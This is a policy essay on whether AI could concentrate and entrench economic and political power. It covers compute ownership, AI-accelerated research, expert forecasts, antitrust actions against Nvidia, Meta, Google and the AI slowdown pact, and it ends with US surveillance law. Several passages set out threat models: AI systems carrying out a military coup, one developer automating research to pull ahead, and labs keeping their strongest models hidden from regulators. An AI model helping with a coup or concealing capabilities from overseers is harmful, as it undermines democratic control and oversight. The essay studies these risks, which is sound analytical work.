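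A company without competitors could have a real veto over how a government uses its technology, but no AI developer is in that position today. TSMC and Nvidia are harder to replace, but a chip maker has little control over how a customer uses chips it has already delivered. Cloud companies can cut off a customer at any time, as Microsoft did, and there are only a few large ones.

Even then, a government can change the law, tax the company, prosecute its managers or use emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, and the company has no equivalent powers. In a confrontation between the US government and an American AI company, the government is therefore more likely to prevail, unless courts or voters restrain it. Foreign governments that depend on American suppliers have less power to compel them, and the US government can interrupt the supply, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered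 in June.

Competition between AI suppliers has mixed effects on the concentration of power. It makes it harder for one company to dictate to a government, but easier for the government to find a company that will do what others won't. A rule meant to stop the government from using AI in a particular way therefore has to bind the government itself, whichever supplier it chooses.

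## Whether power gained from today's AI would last as AI improves

Companies and governments that gain power from today's AI could lose it when better systems arrive. The near-term argument assumes that they would keep it, which depends on three further claims:

1. The companies and governments that now hold compute, data and state contracts are in the best position to obtain stronger AI.
2. Stronger AI adds to their lead.
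3. The workers, officials and institutions that could have objected lose their bargaining power.

A company could stay ahead of every rival and still have to answer to its staff, the courts and voters. The argument therefore depends on the loss of bargaining power.

### Who is best placed to obtain stronger AI

The advantage of owning many chips today will shrink quickly if the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing as it did in 2025, when it tripled. At that rate, the chips now in use will make up a third of the total in one year and a ninth in two. The five hyperscalers that owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 can keep that share only by buying about 71% of the new chips as well.

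They have the money to do so, and a chip shortage tends to favour established customers. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had worked at a start-up that struggled to get dedicated chips because the main cloud companies put their existing corporate clients first. This is one person's experience, but it is what one would expect when chips are scarce.

Governments may also help the leading AI developers stay ahead. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects competition with China to push the US government to exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data, and then to fund and protect a few of them in a partnership he calls "the AI complex". But a government can withdraw its support, as the Pentagon did when it fell out with Anthropic.

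### Whether stronger AI adds to a lead

AI already helps its developers build better AI. In autumn 2026 four researchers from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the result properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence to keep it from competitors.

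The UK's AI Security Institute sent the prime minister similar evidence on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, the institute wrote that each OpenAI researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. It also warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A developer could then have a lead that its rivals and regulators know little about. The institute acknowledged that shortages of compute and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

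Faster research can widen the gap in ability between two developers even if the follower is never more than four months behind. Suppose both improve by one unit a month, and the leader is four units ahead when AI doubles the leader's pace. The follower reaches that same level four months later, and its pace doubles too. By then the leader is eight units ahead, but the follower is still four months behind because it now improves by two units a month.

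If the follower lacked the compute to speed up, it would fall further behind. After a year it would be 16 units behind, or 16 months of progress at its own pace.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months on average, but that short lag is less reassuring if AI research keeps accelerating. Whether a leader's power would last depends largely on whether it could use those four months to do something its rivals can't undo.

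### How people could lose their bargaining power

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, bases his account on the history of democracy. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power because they feared riots, strikes and revolution. They also depended on workers, which gave them a reason to support public education and healthcare. If AI and robots did the work, and AI surveillance made revolt harder, elites would have much less reason to share anything.

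This could happen even if many companies competed to sell AI, because owners of every kind would need fewer workers. Carvalho adds that the power to strike could pass from workers to AI companies, because a company that supplied much of a country's intellectual labour could threaten to withdraw it. He assumes human-level AI and describes all this as a tail risk, meaning an extreme but unlikely outcome.

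*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument about governments. Healthy, educated citizens are more productive and pay more tax, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. It would lose that reason if AI companies provided most of its revenue. The United States is a long way from this. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes made up about 84% of federal revenue, and corporate income taxes about 11%.

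80,000 Hours also points out that large projects have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon has about 1.5 million workers. Leaders have to convince workers that the project is at least acceptable, but AI systems might not need convincing.

Both accounts combine steps that today's AI could bring about with steps that need much stronger systems.

| Step | Source | AI required |
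|---|---|---|
| Governments exempt AI developers from ordinary rules | Carvalho | Today's |
| Suppliers raise prices for firms that have reorganised around their AI | Carvalho | Today's, if the firms can't easily switch |
| Many entry-level office jobs disappear | 80,000 Hours | Today's or somewhat better |
| One developer automates its research and pulls far ahead | 80,000 Hours | Stronger: AI that can replace human researchers |
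| AI companies provide most tax revenue | Both | Stronger: AI that can do most paid work |
| Strikes and uprisings lose their force | Both | Stronger: AI and robots that can do most physical work too |
| AI systems carry out a military coup | 80,000 Hours | Stronger: military AI that needs few human operators |

Workers' loss of bargaining power depends mainly on future AI. Automating part of a job can even give the remaining workers more leverage. If 20 engineers run a system that used to need 2,000 people, five of them may be able to stop it.

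AI researchers could be among the first to lose leverage, because their employers are quickly automating research. This would matter to everyone else, since researchers know more than most people about what their companies are doing. OpenAI's employees have already used their influence to stop a political donation by the company's president.

### Five ways power could become entrenched

Stead and Hobbs list five mechanisms that could make concentrated power very hard to reverse. They describe the mechanisms in general terms, but real cases show how close each one is to happening.

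Under unitary leadership, a ruler or chief executive no longer depends on senior colleagues and staff. That dependence mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and many of the soldiers and police he sent to parliament were slow to carry out their orders. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down within three hours. Today's AI can't storm a building, but obedient machines that could might have kept the members out.

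Human redundancy removes the influence people have when others need their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, though the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Google would have had less reason to listen if it could have replaced the protesters with software.

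A lead can also keep renewing itself, which Stead and Hobbs call entrenched superiority. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, may be the best existing example. In 2012, its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought a rival machine to market. ASML's lead comes from decades of engineering and does not depend on AI improving itself.

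Values lock-in would occur if AI systems preserved a ruler's or company's values after people would otherwise have changed them. Perplexity released an uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 about a month after the original, which suggests that values are easy to change in a model whose weights are public. Only the developer can change the values of a closed model.

Technological dependency is the mechanism that needs the least AI progress. Federal agencies could replace Anthropic's products when President Trump ordered them to, because several companies sold similar models. The same order would be much harder to carry out if agencies had spent ten years building systems around one supplier, especially if the staff who knew how to work without AI had retired.

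### Whether new technology would bring new leaders

New technology has often unseated the leaders of the computer industry. IBM dominated mainframes, but Microsoft and Intel gained the most from personal computers. Intel later supplied the great majority of processors for data centres, until AI shifted spending to Nvidia's chips. In AI, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product, and OpenAI's early lead over other developers did not last.

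These changes did not spread power very widely. The leading product has changed more often than the ownership of the infrastructure. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already very large companies before language models became widely used, and they are now among the largest owners of compute. Anthropic overtook most of its competitors in models but rents its chips mainly from Amazon and Google.

New technology is an even weaker check on governments. A police force keeps its cameras, records and legal powers whichever company makes the best model, and it can buy that model.

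Capabilities may also spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. Carvalho accepts that developers would lose most of their market power if human-level AI were cheap. They could not threaten to cut customers off, because anyone could run a similar system. But he thinks the profits might go to companies with popular applications, as Google and Facebook gained more from the internet than many of the firms that built its infrastructure.

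80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might remain distributed. AI research may speed up only slightly before it reaches a limit, and most people who have power now, including voters and the media, will try to keep it. AI could also be too unreliable for a coup, since it might turn on the plotters.

Another objection is that society changes more slowly than AI does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as a transformative technology but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories adopted electricity slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but by 1920 electric motors provided only about half of the power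 in American factories, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from them.

If AI spreads in a similar way, a developer with a large lead in research could not quickly turn it into control of the economy. Rivals would have time to catch up, and legislatures to act. But slow change can also preserve power, because an organisation that takes ten years to adopt a supplier's AI may take years to get rid of it. Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and both descriptions apply here.

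### Whether early concentration matters if the near term is short

Some forecasters expect much stronger AI very soon. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

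Their main evidence is METR's work at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then extrapolate several trends. For example, the automation of Anthropic's research tasks points to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group could revise its forecast again if METR's estimate proves too high. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,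 Mowshowitz agrees that progress is speeding up but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, current control of compute and the leading developers matters a great deal. New chip factories take years to build, so a company without a chip supply for 2027 has little chance of catching up. The law may also come too late. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems do not begin until December 2027, and Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon took about six months to produce rulings that can still be challenged.

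If much stronger AI arrives soon, other kinds of early concentration would matter less. Companies need time to lock in customers and build political influence, and public agencies do not become dependent on a supplier in a year. Its early arrival would also weaken the case for treating the monopolisation of existing AI as a distinct near-term risk, because the stronger AI would cause most of the entrenchment.

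A transition lasting decades would reverse these effects. Rivals could build factories and develop their own chips, so today's hold on compute would matter less. But governments could use surveillance against the opposition through several elections, and agencies could lose the ability to work without their suppliers. The argument that existing AI alone can entrench power is therefore more plausible if progress is slow.

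### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited participants through a database, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work, or three substantial publications or similar contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by referral, 163 took part. The full panel had 272 participants, 79% of whom completed all three rounds.

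For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that these institutions took practical, cost-effective precautions. Eighty of the 272 experts claimed expertise in power centralisation.

Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24 risks for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, behind three risks that scored 3.49. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, and 11% with precautions. Only two of the five most severe risks had a higher chance of catastrophe: dangerous AI capabilities, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. When the whole panel chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

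The 18% figure covers more than the risk of permanent rule by a few. The study's definition of the risk also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected a huge financial loss but no dictatorship could therefore have given a high estimate.

The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. If half had answered 1% and the other half 35%, the average would still have been 18%. The published 95% confidence interval, 12% to 25%, measures uncertainty in the average, not the range of opinion. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and they list power centralisation among the risks that are especially hard to judge because there are no past cases to count.

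The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, since some members had nominated themselves and each rated only risks in their own field. They also specialised in AI risk and had no proven record of forecasting.

One expert, arguing that centralisation was already happening, overstated how much the largest US companies had grown. The expert said the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, had roughly quadrupled their share of the index in five years, to 38%. Their share was already more than a quarter in 2020, so it had grown by less than half.

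Expert judgement is more useful for finding plausible mechanisms than for estimating how likely they are. One participant in the study called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. This resembles the argument that today's leaders will stay ahead, but the study did not cover whether power gained by 2030 would last beyond then.

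## How competition law deals with dominant AI companies

Competition law gives authorities three ways to deal with a powerful AI company. They can stop it from buying another company, act against it for abusing a dominant position, or make it follow rules written in advance for companies that control access to customers.

| Tool | What an authority must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | The deal is likely to reduce competition substantially | Weeks for a simple deal, often about a year for a difficult one |
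| Rules against abuse of dominance | The company is dominant and has harmed competition by means other than a better product | Usually years |
| Rules for gatekeepers | The company controls an important route between businesses and their customers | Up to about a year to designate the company, then six months for it to comply (in the EU) |

Merger control requires regulators to predict how a deal will affect competition. This is difficult in a young industry, but blocking a merger is much easier than undoing it later. Under the US Clayton Act, the Justice Department or the FTC can sue to stop an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Companies have to report large deals in advance and usually wait at least 30 days before completing them. The European Commission has 25 working days for a first review and normally 90 more for an in-depth one.

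In an abuse case, the authority usually has to define a market before it can show that a company dominates it. OpenAI has a much larger share of a market for chatbots than of one that also includes search engines, so it and the authority could spend months disputing the definition. The authority must then prove that the company abused its dominance. Such EU investigations have no legal deadline.

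The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 avoids much of this argument. The Commission presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above its rivals', even if no one can prove that this does harm. The Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants, but the EU adopted it shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and its list of covered services does not include AI models as such.

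### Nvidia and the risk of foreclosure

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The concern is that Nvidia could use its control of the site to shut out rival chip makers, which competition law calls foreclosure.

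Suppose Nvidia bought Hugging Face and then made models adapted for AMD's chips harder to find there. An authority would ask whether this could work, whether it would pay and whether competition would suffer. It could work only if developers would not move to another site. If Hugging Face earned $200 million a year and lost half of that as annoyed users left, the loss would be $100 million. AMD's data-centre sales are running at about $34 billion a year. If 1% of them moved to Nvidia, Nvidia would gain $340 million in revenue and, at its recent margin of 66 cents on the dollar, about $224 million in profit, which is more than twice the loss. But AMD could easily survive losing 1% of those sales, so the authority would need evidence of a larger effect before it could block the deal on these grounds.

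Nvidia has said that Hugging Face will stay independent and will not favour Nvidia's hardware. The promise would be stronger if an authority made it a binding condition of approval. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department's questions do not mean that it will sue.

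The Justice Department is also investigating how Nvidia sells its chips, in an inquiry that began under President Biden. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. Such a practice could be a more serious case of foreclosure than the Hugging Face deal. During a shortage, a customer who prefers a rival's networking equipment might buy Nvidia's to avoid waiting for chips, even if Nvidia did not change its prices.

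Authorities in the UK, the EU, France, South Korea and China have examined Nvidia too. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, judged that these efforts had largely stalled and were also at risk because governments partnering with Nvidia were eager to build AI infrastructure. Nvidia's largest customers have been signing contracts for other companies' chips, so the market may look quite different by the time a judge rules on any lawsuit that results from the US inquiry.

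### Deals that avoid merger review

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its engineers without formally buying the company. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* values the deal at $20 billion. Lawyers call this kind of deal an acqui-hire. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that such deals often escape merger review because no voting shares or productive assets change hands. The buyer can still get most of what made the smaller company a potential rival.

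Microsoft had made a similar deal in 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot developer, hiring almost all of its staff, including its chief executive. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed this as a merger and cleared it. The European Commission never reached a decision because of technical limits on its jurisdiction. US authorities have yet to act against acqui-hires, although FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that his agency was examining whether companies should have to report such deals. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, published in April, would allow closer scrutiny of deals that may remove a future competitor.

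Investments can give a large company influence over a smaller one without a takeover. The CMA found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. This count doesn't measure how much influence the six companies have, because a minor investment counts the same as Microsoft's multibillion-dollar stake in OpenAI.

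FTC staff looked more closely at three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Their January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, drew on information the FTC ordered the companies to provide. In return for their investments, the cloud companies variously received a share of the developers' revenue or profits, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, and a degree of exclusivity. The developers also had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. For instance, if a cloud company invested $4 billion on condition that the developer spend $3 billion of it on the investor's servers, most of the money would come back as sales.

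The staff were concerned that partnerships could harm competition by leaving other developers short of compute and skilled engineers. Partnerships could also make it more expensive for the developer involved to switch cloud companies, and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and commercial information about a competitor. The report described these as risks and did not find that any of the companies had broken the law.

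Merger control is poorly suited to partnerships, because one company can gain influence over another gradually and there may be no clear moment of takeover. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained outright control. The CMA also could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales and market share were too small. Tests based on sales are likely to miss young AI companies, whose value lies mostly in what they may sell later.

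Customers have also challenged these partnerships. A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, arguing that it had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. OpenAI now rents compute from several companies anyway. The exclusivity seems to have ended less because of any authority's actions than because OpenAI needed more chips than Microsoft could supply, though regulators' attention may have helped.

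### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp, barring companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants through the app. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions, but from 15 January 2026 Meta's own assistant was the only general-purpose one on WhatsApp. Verdict's *EC signals interim measures over Meta’s WhatsApp AI restrictions* reports that the European Commission thinks Meta is probably dominant in consumer messaging in Europe and probably abused that position by refusing to let competitors reach people through WhatsApp.

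Meta replied that people can find chatbots in app stores, on websites and in many other places, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. This is a good answer in OpenAI's case, since ChatGPT reached around a billion people without relying on WhatsApp. It is less convincing for an unknown start-up, which could gain a lot from appearing in an app that people already open every day.

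Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee, which the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said was too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access on the old terms while the investigation continues. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue for ignoring it. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid service for free.

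The Commission has since published its reasoning. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee gave them meaningful access.

The order came less than five months after Meta's rivals lost access, which is quick for competition law. The Commission could move fast because an interim order requires only a probable breach of the law and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. A faster decision is also more likely to be wrong, and if Meta eventually wins, it may have carried its rivals' messages free for three years. But some of the smaller rivals might have gone out of business before a final decision. The same case would be harder to bring in the United States, where courts rarely make even a monopolist deal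 with its competitors.

### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the EU's two largest cloud providers, are gatekeepers, although neither meets the Digital Markets Act's usual thresholds. A cloud company may have fewer direct users than a social network, even though millions of people depend on the hospitals, banks and shops that run on its servers. The Commission therefore examined whether the two companies had an entrenched position between businesses and their customers. It noted that AI tools and partnerships have become important to how customers choose a cloud provider, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*.

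Amazon replied that the Commission had overlooked the range of cloud services available in Europe and might discourage investment. Microsoft pointed to the growth of Google Cloud, which would be free of the new duties. That objection has some merit, because Google's share of worldwide cloud spending is only three percentage points below Microsoft's. But worldwide figures don't show how close Google is in the EU, and the Commission could investigate Google later.

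A final designation would mainly help customers leave, including businesses that had built their AI systems on one cloud. Gatekeepers have to make it easier to move data out and to use their services alongside other companies' products. Designation would not ease the shortage of chips, which is a large part of why renting them is so expensive.

Experience with other gatekeepers suggests that change may be slow. Mayer Brown reports that 56 formal requests to make other products work with one mobile platform have produced no working solutions. An authority does not have to prove harm when rules are set in advance, but it still has to get a reluctant company to make technical changes.

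### Break-ups and rules of conduct

Two judges have found that Google held illegal monopolies, and both refused to break it up. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had protected its search monopoly through exclusive deals that gave its search engine a favoured place on phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but on 2 September 2025 Mehta instead banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The ban also covers Google's Gemini chatbot, which makes it harder for Google to use such deals to dominate AI assistants.

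Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in online advertising. One is for the software that publishers use to manage advertising space on their websites, and the other is for the exchanges that auction that space. Google had tied its products in the two markets together. The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell its exchange, AdX, but she refused on 2 September 2026 and released her full opinion two weeks later.

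According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, the judge imposed rules on Google instead of making it sell AdX, its ad exchange. Google may no longer tie AdX to its software for publishers. It must give rival publisher software the same real-time AdX bids as its own, and let publishers take their data elsewhere. It must also drop a rule that stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's expert estimated that this change alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, leaving a publisher with about $3.40 more from every $100 of advertising. The rules will last six years, and a monitor with access to Google's source code will check that it complies.

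The argument for a break-up is that Google profits from favouring itself as long as it owns both the exchange and the publishers' software, yet the rules require it to act against that interest for six years. The Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*). A separate owner of the exchange, AdX, would have no reason to favour Google's software, so nobody would need to monitor it for such favouritism. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies.

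Brinkema refused mainly because a US court can order a break-up only if there is a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google had broken the law, but it had also invested heavily, made acquisitions that regulators had cleared, and brought in advertisers through its search engine. The government could not show that the illegal conduct had contributed enough to the monopoly.

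She also doubted that a sale would work. The government had not identified a viable buyer, and AdX is entangled with Google systems containing more than 100 million lines of code. Moving comparable systems has taken five to eight years, while Google can implement the new rules within 15 months. During the trial, she raised the possibility that Microsoft, an obvious buyer, would face an antitrust review, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*. A sale would also almost certainly have had to wait for Google's appeals.

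It is too early to know whether the rules of conduct will restore competition. Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after the search ruling, so investors evidently did not expect it to hurt the company much, though enthusiasm about AI explains part of the rise. Google plans to appeal against part of Brinkema's finding that it broke the law, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. The decision on remedies in the advertising case came more than three and a half years after the government filed it in January 2023, and the leading AI models change several times in that period.

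Some separations in AI would be much easier than selling AdX. Amazon could sell its stake in Anthropic without anyone having to rewrite software, and the shares and similar securities it holds have plenty of potential buyers. Google's chips, data centres and Gemini models are far more closely connected, and a judge who followed Brinkema would probably hesitate to order their separation. It is better to prevent that kind of integration than to try to undo it, which is another reason why gaps in merger control matter.

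### When developers agree to slow down

Competition law can also stop AI companies from cooperating, even when they say the purpose is safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for AI developers to slow down until safety research caught up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises his three steps. Each developer would first give independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments would extend the limits to the rest of the world.

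The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the competitors illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They seek a court order to stop this and damages of three times their losses.

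Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on what executives said in public. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written in an essay that some of these conversations would need a government waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

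The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. They also do not object to each company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

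A 1978 Supreme Court decision supports this view. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an association cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If a judge classed the AI developers' conduct as a bare agreement to restrict output, it would be illegal whatever its benefits, but if the judge saw it as part of a legitimate joint project, the court would weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

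The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and the weeks of joint work could have concerned safety tests rather than the pace of development. The case was still in progress in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

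Existing law allows much safety work. If one developer discovers a trick that gets chatbots to help with a cyberattack, it can warn the others, and all of them can fix the problem while still competing. But if they agree not to release new models before June, customers lose a choice. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar distinction and cites a 2014 policy statement in which US authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

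AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). "Moat-digging" is Ferguson's term for the companies building a barrier around their own market. Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance on what is allowed. The Chamber is a business lobby, so its experts might have been expected to be keener on an exemption. Guidance would leave a serious gap, because it would tell companies when the government intends to sue but would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from going to court.

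A slowdown wouldn't necessarily entrench the leading developers. Their lead over the best open-weight models is only a few months, and it would shrink if they slowed down while everyone else carried on. Ferguson's worry about entrenchment makes more sense if the leaders helped write safety standards that every developer had to meet, because a small company might not be able to afford the tests. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the need for a private agreement, and Congress could make the standards cheaper for small developers to meet. But the leading companies would lobby over what the law required.

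### What competition law cannot reach

Competition law does not forbid dominance itself, so authorities could not break up ASML just because it has no competitor. US law does not stop a lawful monopolist from charging high prices. EU law forbids a dominant company from charging unfair prices, but authorities seldom bring such cases because a fair price is difficult to determine.

Competition law also does little to limit companies' political influence directly. In the 1950s a group of American railways ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, does not cover attempts to influence the government, even when competitors work together to harm a rival. AI developers that are not allowed to agree among themselves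 to slow down can therefore jointly lobby for a law that slows everyone down, or for one that mainly burdens their smaller competitors. Competition law can still weaken a company's political influence indirectly, by reducing the profits that pay for it.

Competition law does not limit what a state does with the AI it buys. It might stop a maker of facial recognition software from overcharging the police, but it does not govern whom the police use the software to find. More competition could also make surveillance cheaper.

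Governments also decide when to enforce competition law, which gives them power over the companies it covers. In September 2025, while Chinese and American officials were in trade talks in Madrid, China's competition authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the finding was useful to China in the talks.

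The United States has a similar problem. Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, took direct control of the department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. The division is investigating Nvidia, in which President Trump has disclosed owning shares. In November Trump said he had made a deal with Nvidia's board for the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*. NDTV found no indication in October that Trump was involved in the antitrust investigation. But a company under investigation has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the president, even if he never mentions the case.

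## How law limits AI surveillance

American law mainly regulates how the government obtains information about people. Once an agency lawfully holds a record, few rules limit how it may search that record or combine it with others. AI makes this gap more important because it lets an agency learn far more about people from the records it already holds.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect to find evidence, and the warrant must specify what the police may search. The amendment does not restrict something as a search if courts do not consider it one.

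### One woman's journey in three records

Suppose police want to know whether a woman went to a political meeting on Saturday. She drove there with her phone in her bag, so they could look for evidence of the trip in three places.

| Source of the record | Permission from a judge | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Demand it from the company behind an app on her phone | Normally a warrant | The company may no longer hold the data |
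| Buy it from a data broker | Usually none | The agency's own policies, its budget and a few state laws |
| Search licence-plate cameras | Usually none | State laws, police rules and how long the data is kept |

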